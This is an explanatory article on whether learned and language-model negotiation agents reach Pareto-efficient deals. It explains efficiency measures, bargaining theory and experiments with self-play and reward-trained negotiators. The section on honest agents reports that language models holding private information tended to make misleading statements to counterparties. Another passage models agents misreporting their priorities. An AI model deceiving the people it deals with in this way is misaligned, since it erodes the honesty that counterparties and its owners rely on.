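# Do learned negotiation agents reach Pareto-efficient deals?

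## What an efficient deal is and how it is scored

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software agents make, reject and accept offers, with one another or with people. Researchers have worked on such agents since the 1980s, and for most of that time programmers wrote the strategies by hand. More recently, agents have learned their strategies from practice or have run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Companies now use them for real purchases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart has language-model agents negotiate small contracts across thousands of suppliers.

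Nearly all bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties gain by agreeing but disagree over how to share the gain. An agent can fail its owner by giving too much away, but two agents can also agree on terms that leave both parties worse off than other terms would have. A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Whether learned agents are found to reach such deals depends partly on the agents and partly on how efficiency is measured, because the same agreement can score zero on one common measure and perfectly on another.

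### Three books, two hats and a ball

Suppose two parties, A and B, must divide three books, two hats and one ball. A values each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. B values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each party, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The format comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which pairs of online workers, and later trained programs, divided piles like this one by chatting in English.

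The points are utilities, numbers that measure how much a party values an outcome. Here they are private, meaning each side knows its own utilities but not the other's.

An obvious compromise is to split the items roughly evenly. A takes one hat, one book and the ball, and B takes the other hat and two books. Each side gets 5 points, written (5,5) with A's utility first. This split looks fair but is wasteful, because both sides do better if A takes both hats and B takes the rest. A then has 6 points and B has 8, so (6,8) dominates (5,5). Both can gain because a hat is worth three times as much to A as to B, while a book or the ball is worth twice as much to B as to A. Each side can therefore give up what it values less for what it values more. This kind of trade is possible only in multi-issue negotiation, where the parties bargain over several terms at once.

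There are 24 ways to divide the pile. They include seven pairs of utilities for which no other division is better for one side and at least as good for the other: (0,10), (3,9), (6,8), (7,6), (8,4), (9,2) and (10,0). Together these make up the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient deals. The frontier bends at (6,8). From there, A can gain a point only by taking a book or the ball, which lowers B's score by two, and B can gain a point only by taking a hat, which lowers A's score by three.

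At (10,0), one end of the list, A takes everything. The deal is efficient because B cannot gain anything without a loss to A. Efficiency in this sense means only that nothing is wasted, so a grossly unfair deal can still be efficient.

Whether a party should accept an efficient deal also depends on what it gets without one. In the example, no deal is worth 0 to each side, so no division leaves anyone worse off than walking away. Suppose B has an offer elsewhere worth 4 points. The deals (9,2) and (10,0) are still on the frontier, since any improvement for B would leave A with less, but B should refuse both. Individual rationality is the rule that a party never accepts a deal worse than no deal. In a sale, this limit is the reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept.

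### How a program learns to bargain

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each turn it receives an observation, such as its own values for the items and the offers so far, and then makes an offer, accepts one or walks away. At the end it receives a reward, typically its own utility from the deal and zero for no deal, and a learning rule makes the choices that tend to precede high rewards more likely. The program needs a partner to practice with, and the simplest choice is a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Lewis and colleagues used a variant of self-play in 4,086 simulated conversations. One copy learned while the other stayed fixed, because when both learned at once their messages drifted away from human English. A negotiator built on a large language model has already learned to write from an enormous body of text, so it can bargain without practice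 once a prompt states its role, limits and goal. It acts by writing messages or by issuing structured commands called tool calls, such as one that makes an offer at a stated price. Developers can then train it further with the same kind of reward. When either kind of agent is trained to increase its own utility, the training does not directly reward the pair for reaching the frontier.

### Four measures of the same deal

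Researchers mostly score agreements in four ways. The table applies all of them to the frontier of the example and to the even split.

| What A takes | Utilities (A,B) | Pareto-efficient? | Distance to frontier | Joint surplus share | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0,10) | Yes | 0 | 10/14 = 71% | 0 |
| One hat | (3,9) | Yes | 0 | 12/14 = 86% | 27 |
| Both hats | (6,8) | Yes | 0 | 14/14 = 100% | 48 |
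| Both hats, one other item | (7,6) | Yes | 0 | 13/14 = 93% | 42 |
| Both hats, two other items | (8,4) | Yes | 0 | 12/14 = 86% | 32 |
| Both hats, three other items | (9,2) | Yes | 0 | 11/14 = 79% | 18 |
| Everything | (10,0) | Yes | 0 | 10/14 = 71% | 0 |
| One hat, one book, the ball | (5,5) | No | 2.24 | 10/14 = 71% | 25 |

A deal is either Pareto-efficient or not. The Pareto rate is the share of agreements, over many negotiations, that lie on the frontier. A major advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require comparing A's points with B's. But it is crude, because a deal that narrowly misses the frontier counts the same as one that falls far short. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing what share of the possible deals are efficient. In the example, 10 of the 24 possible divisions are efficient, so a program that chose a division at random would have an expected Pareto rate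 of about 42%.

Distance to the frontier is a less crude measure. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) defines it as the straight-line distance, in utilities, from the agreement to the nearest outcome on the frontier. For (5,5) the nearest is (7,6), two points away on A's scale and one on B's, so the distance is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. A literature review, *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), lists two drawbacks. First, finding the frontier can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible deals multiplies with every added issue. Some of the scenarios that Renting and colleagues used for training had 400,000 outcomes. Second, the distance doesn't measure how good the deal is for any particular party.

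A tournament that Renting and colleagues ran among 17 agents, with utility scaled from 0 to 1, shows that drawback. One agent, RandomCounterOfferParty, gave nearly everything away and still produced very efficient deals. It had the lowest average utility, 0.440, while its opponents averaged 0.957 against it. Its mean distance to the frontier was 0.045, among the best in the field, compared with 0.087 for the winner, which had a utility of 0.795.

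The joint surplus share is the two parties' combined gain divided by the largest combined gain available. In the example, the largest total is 14, at (6,8). The deals (5,5) and (10,0) both total 10, so each scores 71%. The random program would also average a total of 10, so a 71% share is no better than chance here.

The Nash product multiplies the gains instead of adding them:

(A's utility − A's utility from no deal) × (B's utility − B's utility from no deal)

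The product of the two sides' gains is high only when both gain. A (5,5) deal scores 25, a (10,0) deal scores 0, and the best possible deal here scores 48. The measure comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which sets a few conditions on what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should agree to: they never pick a deal when another would be better for both, they fare equally when their situations are symmetric, and removing options they would not have chosen does not change their choice. It proves that only the deal with the largest product meets these conditions. Later researchers often treat that deal as the fair one, as in *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Dividing by the maximum makes scores comparable across negotiations, and *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026)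 defines its "Nash efficiency" this way. By this measure, the (5,5) deal scores 25/48, or 52%.

(10,0) scores better than (5,5) on Pareto status and distance, the same on joint surplus share, and worse on the Nash product.

Some researchers add conditions to their measures to rule out one-sided deals. In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), an early reinforcement-learning study, a negotiation counts as optimal only if the deal is Pareto-efficient and both agents score above zero. A (10,0) deal would fail, but (9,2) would pass, so the condition is hard to defend as a standard of fairness. In *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, Clyman (1995) argues that every possible measure of joint performance ranks particular ways of sharing as best in at least some settings, which gives a negotiator who tries to score well on it a reason to act against his or her own interest.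 Clyman concludes that no universally applicable measure can exist. This is a reason to look at several measures together with each side's own utility, and to be wary of efficiency claims based on one number.

### Haggling over a price

In many experiments, the agents negotiate only over price. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a bicycle and the seller will accept no less than $60. The range between these two reservation prices is called the zone of possible agreement (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). At any price *p* in this range, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60, so the total gains from trade are always $40. Every price in the range, even one as bad for the buyer as $99, is Pareto-efficient because a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other.

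The headline score in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in price negotiation, is called surplus efficiency. The name can mislead, because the score measures how well the tested agent does for itself. It is the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's share of the gains when it agrees, counted over negotiations in which a worthwhile deal exists. An agent that closes 90% of those deals and takes 40% of the gains each time scores 36%, although the counterpart gets another 54% of the gains and only 10% are lost to failed negotiations.

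Value can still be lost in a price negotiation, most obviously when the two sides fail to reach a deal. If the buyer and the seller of the bicycle walk away, they miss out on the $40 of benefit that a deal would have created.

Delay can also waste surplus if a deal loses value while the parties negotiate. In experiments by Liang and Xu, language models negotiated 9,840 contracts between a buyer and a supplier, each specifying a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the first-best surplus, which is the most that fully informed parties could have created. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When Liang and Xu reduced the surplus slightly for each extra round, delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the first-best surplus. The importance of this result depends on how much value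 is lost in each round, which may be almost none for two programs that answer within seconds. Liang and Xu present the discounting as a stress test, not as an estimate of how much anyone minds waiting.

Agents can also lose value by making deals that should not happen. If the buyer values the bicycle at $50 and the seller values it at $60, any sale reduces total value by $10, so the efficient outcome is no deal. Agents can also settle outside the zone even when a mutually beneficial price exists. At $110, the buyer with the $100 limit loses $10 and the seller gains $50. A measure of joint surplus does not detect this failure because the sale still creates $40 in total, but the deal violates individual rationality because the buyer would be better off without it.

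In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models reached agreement in 159 of 162 contract negotiations, and 15.1% of those agreements left a party worse off than they would have been without a contract. Liang and Xu found loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations between their weakest class of models, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and none for the strongest.

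Multi-issue bargaining is open to all of these losses, and the agreement itself can also be inefficient, which cannot happen in a pure price negotiation. Splitting the books and hats evenly is a quick deal that benefits both sides, but it leaves 4 of 14 points unclaimed. An agent that handles prices perfectly may never have shown whether it can find the trade of hats for books, so results from price-only experiments are weak evidence about its ability to trade across issues.

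### When money can change hands

Fewer ways of dividing the items are efficient when the agents can also pay each other. Suppose each point is worth $1 and A starts with everything, at (10,0). The books and the ball are together worth $4 to A and $8 to B. If B buys them for $6, A has hats worth $6 plus $6 in cash, for a total of $12, and B gains $2 after the payment. Both are better off, so (10,0) is no longer efficient. By the same argument, the only efficient division is the one with the largest total, in which A gets the hats and B gets the rest. Payments then determine how they share the $14. For example, a $1 payment from B to A turns (6,8) into (7,7).

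When the parties can pay each other freely, an efficient deal is one that maximizes joint surplus, so a joint surplus share below 100% proves waste. Without payments, a deal can fall below 100% and still be efficient. For example, (3,9), (8,4) and (10,0) are all efficient even though their totals are below the maximum of 14.

Nash worked through a barter of this sort, in which Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution without money, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the sum would rise to 18, but Jack's gain would drop to 4 and the product to 56. With money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack enough for each to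 gain 9.

When a contract includes a price, and any change in that price raises one side's utility by exactly as much as it lowers the other's, the price cancels out of the total. Only the remaining terms, such as delivery or warranty, affect the total, and a deal is efficient only if those terms maximize it. This is why AgenticPay, the benchmark that Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Chats to Markets*, can score deals by joint surplus share. If the rules cap the price or the buyer has a fixed budget, however, one side may be unable to compensate the other, and some deals with a lower total can then be efficient.

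### Choices that move the score

Two studies of the same agents can report quite different Pareto rates, depending largely on how they count negotiations that end without a deal. Lewis and colleagues computed the rate over agreements only. Against human partners, their most sophisticated program, which combined reinforcement learning with planning ahead, had a Pareto rate of 82.4%, while a program that just imitated human dialogues had 66.2%. But the planner reached agreement in only 57.2% of its conversations and the imitator in 76.5%. Efficient deals therefore made up 47% of the planner's conversations and 51% of the imitator's, which reverses their ranking. Both sides score zero in this task if they fail to agree, and that is never efficient, so the share of all conversations is the better guide to how often a conversation ended well.

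Something similar may explain a result in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), in which language models negotiated car purchases with ten terms. When both agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted, the mean distance to the frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, on a scale where walking away is worth 0 to a party and its ideal deal is worth 1. But the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%, and the distances cover only agreed deals. If each failure counted as a distance of more than about 0.42, the informed agents would be less efficient on average. A penalty of 0.42 would not be harsh, since the average deal among the uninformed agents lay 0.79 from the walk-away point.

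Scoring failed talks as zero for both sides can also distort the average distance from the Pareto frontier. In the tournament by Renting and colleagues, an agent named HardlinerParty had a mean distance of 0.507, by far the worst, while its agreement ratio and average utility were both 0.496. These figures are consistent with an agent that accepts only its own ideal outcome, worth 1, and scores zero whenever talks fail. If so, its agreements were probably very close to the frontier, and nearly all of its mean distance came from failed talks. Psychologists who study human bargaining have faced the same choice for decades. Some dropped impasses, while others assigned them a score, such as the lowest possible outcome. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, examined impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as outcome measures. The simplest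 remedy is still to publish both figures so that readers can combine them as needed.

Failed negotiations can be hard to identify when agents bargain in free text. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), an automatic check classed 27 of 30 negotiations by a small language model as successes. The check looked for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. Reading the other three transcripts showed that two were real agreements, one in which the agent never wrote the word and one in which it shared a line with other text. The true deal rate was at least 97%, not the recorded 90%. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by having agents submit binding offers and acceptances through tool calls, separately from their chat messages.

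The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is the simplest score, but it ignores how much each deal gains. Suppose one sale would gain $40 and another $2. A pair of agents that closes only one of them has a deal rate of 50%, but it realises 95% of the gains from trade if it closes the large sale and 5% if it closes the small one. A higher rate is also not always better. Bergemann and colleagues tested models on 600 product listings, of which 200 had no price acceptable to both sides. A perfect pair of negotiators would agree on the other 400, and a pair with a 100% deal rate would have made 200 bad deals. Both Bergemann and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore score such cases separately and count agreement in them as an error.

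A Pareto rate also depends on the tolerance, which is how close to the frontier a deal must lie to count as on it. Some tolerance is reasonable when terms such as price or delivery time can take any value in a range, because hardly any deal would fall exactly on the frontier. Liu and colleagues accept deals within 0.05 of it, with utilities measured as fractions of the maximum joint surplus. When there are only a few indivisible items, the Pareto rate rises in jumps as the tolerance grows. In the example, no inefficient division lies closer to the frontier than 2.24 points, so a tolerance of 2 changes nothing. A tolerance of 2.25 counts nine more of the 24 divisions as efficient, including the even split, and raises the random program's Pareto rate from 42% to 79%.

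The last choice, and the least visible, is the units of utility. Nash noted that once the utility of no deal is set to zero, one can still multiply a person's utilities by any positive number without changing the preferences they express. Doubling all of A's values in the example turns (6,8) into (12,8) and (10,0) into (20,0), both with a total of 20. The deal in which A takes everything rises from 71% of the maximum joint surplus to 100%, though neither party's preferences have changed. Distances to the frontier also change. Pareto status and the ranking by Nash product stay the same, since doubling A's utilities doubles every product.

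Most researchers scale utility by giving both sides the same range. Lewis and colleagues make the whole pile worth 10 to each side, and Cosentino and colleagues scale each party's utility from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 at its ideal contract. This convenient scaling assumes that A's best outcome matters exactly as much as B's, even if one has a livelihood at stake and the other is negotiating for amusement. The choice of zero also affects which deals count as gains. Cosentino and colleagues place the walk-away point at the worst contract the rules permit, so practically any agreement counts as a gain for both sides and therefore satisfies individual rationality.

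These calculations require knowing both parties' utilities. In a simulation, the experimenter knows them because they wrote them. For real people, someone must first infer them. The agents know only their own utilities, so they have to look for an efficient deal without being able to calculate the frontier.

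## What bargaining theory predicts

Bargaining theory mostly predicts efficient deals when each party knows the other's utilities. When utilities are private, it predicts that self-interested bargainers will often lose some of the possible gains, and in simple cases it predicts how much. That figure helps in judging learned agents, because a pair that falls short of the Pareto frontier may still be doing as well as two self-interested parties can.

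### When each side knows what the other wants

With the books, hats and ball, Nash's solution is (6,8), the deal with the largest product of gains. Nash assumed efficiency as one of his conditions rather than deriving it from a bargaining process, so his solution does not explain how the parties would find that deal.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes bargaining as a process of alternating offers. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. If the responder refuses, they make their own proposal in the next round. A share received one round later is worth only *d* times as much as the same share now, where *d*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

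Let *x* be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* today. The responder will therefore accept *dx* but nothing less, and the proposer keeps 1 − *dx*. That remainder must equal *x*, so:

proposer's share = 1/(1 + *d*), responder's share = *d*/(1 + *d*)

This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With *d* = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6% and the responder 47.4%. If the bicycle seller makes the first offer, the seller gets about $21 of the $40 gains and the buyer gets about $19, at a price of about $81. As *d* approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches half each, which is also Nash's solution for this pie.

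The players agree at once because the first proposer can calculate what the responder would get by waiting. Waiting shrinks the pie, so an immediate deal can give the responder just as much as waiting would and leave more for the proposer. The outcome is efficient, though it can be lopsided. When the discount factors differ, Rubinstein's formula for the first proposer's share is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). A first proposer with a factor of 0.95 who faces a responder with a factor of 0.9 gets 69% of the pie.

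But full information does not always lead to efficiency. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* changes Rubinstein's model so that the parties also play a game in every round that ends without agreement, much as a union may decide each week whether to strike while contract talks continue. If the players are patient enough, this version can have several equilibria, some of them inefficient, so agreement may be delayed even when both players are rational and fully informed.

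### Why private values cause waste

The central result about private values is a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for the simplest kind of trade, in which a seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may purchase it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so the parties cannot be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. No outsider adds money, and either party can stay out if it expects to lose.

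Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller. The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their values in confidence and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party has a reason to lie to the mediator, because a lie would only switch it to a strategy that does no better in the original game. So it is enough to prove that no mediator can get both honest reports and efficient trade. The theorem therefore also applies to a free conversation between two chatbots, provided that they play an equilibrium.

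The reason is that each side must gain at least as much from honesty as from lying. A buyer who would pay $80 can act like one who would pay only $65, so a procedure that gets the buyer to reveal the $80 must leave the buyer at least as well off as pretending would. The seller can likewise overstate the cost. Suppose a mediator removes the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report then affects its own price. But if the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $60, the buyer pays $60 and the seller receives $80. Each gains $20, although the trade creates only $20 in total, so someone else has to supply the other $20.

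Myerson and Satterthwaite show that changing the rules cannot remove this deficit. When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an efficient procedure needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the average gains from efficient trade.

### How much strategic bargainers lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed one such game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise they do not trade.

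Let *v* be the buyer's value and *c* the seller's cost, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer has a reason to bid below *v*. Raising the bid slightly wins a few more trades, but it also raises the price of every trade that the buyer would have won anyway, by half the increase. The seller has the mirror-image reason to ask for more than *c*. Balancing these effects on both sides gives an equilibrium with simple formulas:

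buyer's bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12, seller's ask = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. On a scale of $0 to $100, a buyer with a value of $100 bids $75, a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $65, and they trade at $70. If the buyer's value is only $80, the bid is $61.67, which is below the ask, so the sale fails and $20 of gains is lost.

To find the average loss, let *g* = *v* − *c* be the gain from a trade. A gain of *g* is possible only if the cost lies between 0 and 1 − *g*, so the probability density of *g* is 1 − *g*. The average gain per pair of traders is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) over all the trades that happen:

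With full efficiency: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, from 0 to 1, = 1/6

In this equilibrium: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

The equilibrium's average gains are (9/64)/(1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%, of the first best. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any other bargaining game with voluntary participation yields higher average gains in this example, so these gains are the second best, meaning the most that parties can achieve in equilibrium when they may hide what they know.

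The deal rate looks much worse. The parties complete only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades, about 56%, but the ones they miss have the least to gain.

In longer negotiations, the waste can be delay. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) models talks in which both sides have private values and neither can commit to a final offer. The two sides have to reveal some of what they know before they can agree, and trade often comes after a costly wait. Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark of 1.25 rounds also comes from an equilibrium with private information, though only the buyer in their supply-chain experiment has any.

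### Judging agents against the second best

Suppose two agents play many negotiations with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they capture 84% of the available gains. They fall about a sixth short of the first best, but 84% is also the most that strategic parties can achieve. Training each agent further for its own benefit should not be expected to close the remaining gap, because no equilibrium closes it.

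The 84% applies only to this example and must be recalculated for other ranges and likelihoods. Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised. That is reasonable, but the theorem proves only that some loss is unavoidable, not that the models' loss is. The bound is also an average over all the values the parties might have had, so it is of little use for judging any single negotiation.

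The theorem does not apply to some experiments. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries. The seller's minimum price for a kilogram of rice lay between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. The parties therefore know that a deal is worthwhile, and a fixed price of $2.10 is acceptable to every possible pair. The models' deal rates of 97.5% to 100% should be judged against a standard of 100%, so they are good but unsurprising.

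Coarse values can have the same effect. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others. An experimenter who draws values from a short list should therefore check whether the theorem applies to that list.

Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. This may matter for people, but an agent trained to maximise average profit is risk-neutral by design.

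### Honest agents can beat the bound

The second-best limit applies only to parties who play an equilibrium. Two agents that submit their true values in the sealed-price game will make every worthwhile trade and score 100%, so a high score can come from naivety rather than skill.

One honest party is enough to beat the bound in this example. If the seller always asks for exactly *c*, the buyer's best reply is to bid two thirds of *v*, and they realise 89% of the first-best gains. But the buyer takes three quarters of the realised gains, and the seller's average profit is only 53% of what it would be in the strategic equilibrium. An owner would not want to deploy this seller, and training the seller on its own profit would push it away from honesty.

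The buyer also bids 1/12 less against the honest seller than in the strategic equilibrium. Honesty therefore need not help in general, because strategic traders may respond by bargaining harder. *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (Saran, 2011) finds that a designer who knows that some traders are honest can raise efficiency by taking their gains and using the money to subsidise extra trades among the strategic ones. Under fixed rules, honest traders can either raise or lower efficiency. They may be more likely to raise it when the parties can talk before bidding. In *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication* (Saran, 2012), which studies this case, the presence of some honest traders leads the strategic ones to misrepresent their values less.

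The problem can remain even when traders don't play equilibrium strategies. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium players with traders who respond to a simple guess about how the other side will behave. If the rules must still give these traders a reason to report truthfully, the earlier analysis broadly carries over.

Current language models seem neither to be honest nor to play the equilibrium that theory predicts. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, when only one side knew both reservation prices, it tended to make misleading statements. Theory predicts that this side should capture most of the gains, but the less informed side captured between 58% and 70% of them, in both roles and for all five models. The second best is therefore a useful reference for these agents, but not an upper bound on their efficiency.

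### Why learning may stop at a bad equilibrium

A learner that maximises its own reward tends to settle once no change it tries increases that reward. If two such learners settle, they have reached something like an equilibrium, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it is efficient. The sealed-price game has many equilibria, including those in the last three rows here.

| How the parties play | Equilibrium? | Share of worthwhile trades made | Share of first-best gains |
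|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit their true values | No | 100% | 100% |
| Honest seller, buyer's best reply | No | 67% | 89% |
| The two formulas above | Yes | 56% | 84% |
| Both trade only at a price of 1/2 | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Buyer always bids 0, seller always asks 1 | Yes | 0% | 0% |

A program that learns by trial and error risks getting stuck in the stalemate in the last row. A buyer that tries a higher bid gets no deal unless it bids 1, and then it pays at least as much as the object is worth. The seller has the same problem in reverse. Neither program is rewarded for changing its offer alone, although both would gain if they moved together.

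People do not reliably find the best equilibrium either. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants mostly set their prices strategically but did not coordinate on a fully efficient equilibrium. A model of gradual, noisy learning explained their behaviour better than the equilibrium models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a buyer and a seller language model together for profit led to an aggressive outcome that favoured the seller and made total gains lower than those of the untrained pair.

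### Why parties misstate their priorities

In multi-issue negotiation, a party can also misstate which issues it cares about. It usually does this by pretending to value something the other side wants, then demanding a concession in return for giving it up.

Suppose A and B report their values for the books, hats and ball to a program that picks the division with the largest Nash product. If both are honest, A gets the hats and the result is (6,8). Now suppose A claims to value each book at 2, each hat at 2 and the ball at 0, although the true values are 1, 3 and 1. The program gives A the hats and a book, and the result, measured by their true values, is (7,6). A gains one point by lying and B loses two, but the deal is still on the frontier.

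If B also misreports its values, both agents do worse. B claims to value each hat at 2 and every other item at 1.5, although its true values are 1 for a hat and 2 for each other item. The program now gives A the three books and B the hats and the ball. The true payoffs are (3,4), half of what each agent would have received if both had been honest. The program worked correctly, but its own score would indicate a good deal because it is calculated from the false values.

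Lying can still lead to an efficient deal. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies parties who report their utilities over several goods to a bargaining rule such as Nash's. One possible equilibrium outcome is the division the parties would reach by trading at market prices from equal budgets, which is efficient. But such an equilibrium requires each lie to fit the other, and B's lie in the example does not fit A's.

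Private priorities are also less of an obstacle if the parties know how much there is to gain. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, studied cases in which the parties know the largest possible joint surplus but not which deal produces it. Efficient trade is then possible if the parties can make rich enough offers. For example, suppose A and B can pay each other and know that the largest joint surplus is $14. A can price every package so that each leaves A with $7. B keeps the rest of the surplus, so B picks the package with the largest total.

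The kind of offers allowed also mattered in the laboratory experiments in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023). People often found the efficient set of issues to trade without knowing each other's values, but this depended on being able to bargain over bundles of issues. More information raised agreement rates when there was little to gain, but could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks. Researchers have since begun to vary what language-model agents know about each other, as in *Who Should Know What?* (2026).

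### Several efficient deals and rival ideas of fairness

Even fully informed parties who want an efficient deal can fail to agree on which one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace some of Nash's conditions and reach a different solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. A and B could each hope for 10 points, so under this solution they gain equally. A lottery achieves this by giving A the hats and one other item two thirds of the time, and only the hats otherwise, so that each expects 6.67 points. A does better under this rule than under Nash's and B does worse, so if each insists on the rule it prefers, they reach no deal and both get nothing.

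In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether learned agents fail in this way. In their simplest game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky at the same time. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Using a shared coin toss to pick between the two gives the largest Nash product, the product of the players' expected payoffs. All three options are efficient, and each can be defended on a reasonable principle.

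The researchers trained pairs of agents in repeated versions of this game, in a more complex game of collecting coins, and in two games with a single obvious way to cooperate. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the last two games, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the others, their performance fell slightly when they followed the same standard of fairness and sharply when they followed different ones. In the coin game, some agents punished a partner that followed a different standard, as if it were cheating.

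Private information cannot explain these failures, because the training method gave the agents access to each other's rewards. An agent can score well in self-play and still have a serious weakness, because it and its copy follow the same convention. The games were very simple, though, and the agents could not discuss which outcome to choose. Agents that can exchange offers or messages may find it easier to agree on one.

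Stastny and colleagues also built agents that accept several ideas of fairness and switch when a partner appears to follow a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted none of the same ideas. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by refusing to consider anything except its favourite outcome. An agent that would accept either Bach or Stravinsky then ends up with whichever one the partner prefers.

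## Agents trained from scratch in simulated negotiations

Since 2017, researchers have trained small neural networks to bargain by rewarding them for the deals they make. They can measure the efficiency of these deals exactly because they set both parties' utilities. They can also change only the reward to see its effect. However, the games are small and the preferences are invented.

### Copying people, then playing for points

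To build their negotiator, Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 chats between pairs of online workers and trained a network to imitate the workers. The network predicted the next word from the conversation so far and its own values for the items, and at the end it predicted who got what. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

The researchers then trained a copy of the imitator by reinforcement learning on its own score, with the original as its partner. After each chat, the update made the words the learner had used more likely if its score was above a running average and less likely if it was below, with the most weight on words near the end. After every four updates, the researchers updated the learner once on the human chats to keep its English intelligible.

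In the last stage, planning, the program drafted 10 candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each one, and sent the candidate that gave it the highest average score. It could simulate the conversation because the network had learned to predict both sides' words. Planning can be used with or without the reward training, so there are four programs to compare. These are their results against the imitator, with scores averaged over agreed deals.

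| Program | Its own score | Imitator's score | Total | Deal rate | Pareto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 6.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 7.9 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Planning | 7.9 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward training and planning | 8.8 | 4.5 | 13.3 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Reward training raised the share of Pareto-efficient deals by nine percentage points but barely changed the two sides' combined score. The program gained 1.7 points per deal while its partner lost 1.5, so most of the program's gain came at its partner's expense.

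A transfer like this can raise the Pareto rate by itself, because one-sided deals are often efficient. In the earlier example with three books, two hats and a ball, all five divisions that give A at least 8 points are on the frontier, compared with only three of the 11 that give A between 4 and 7 points. A program that simply held out for more would get a higher Pareto rate without learning anything about what B wants.

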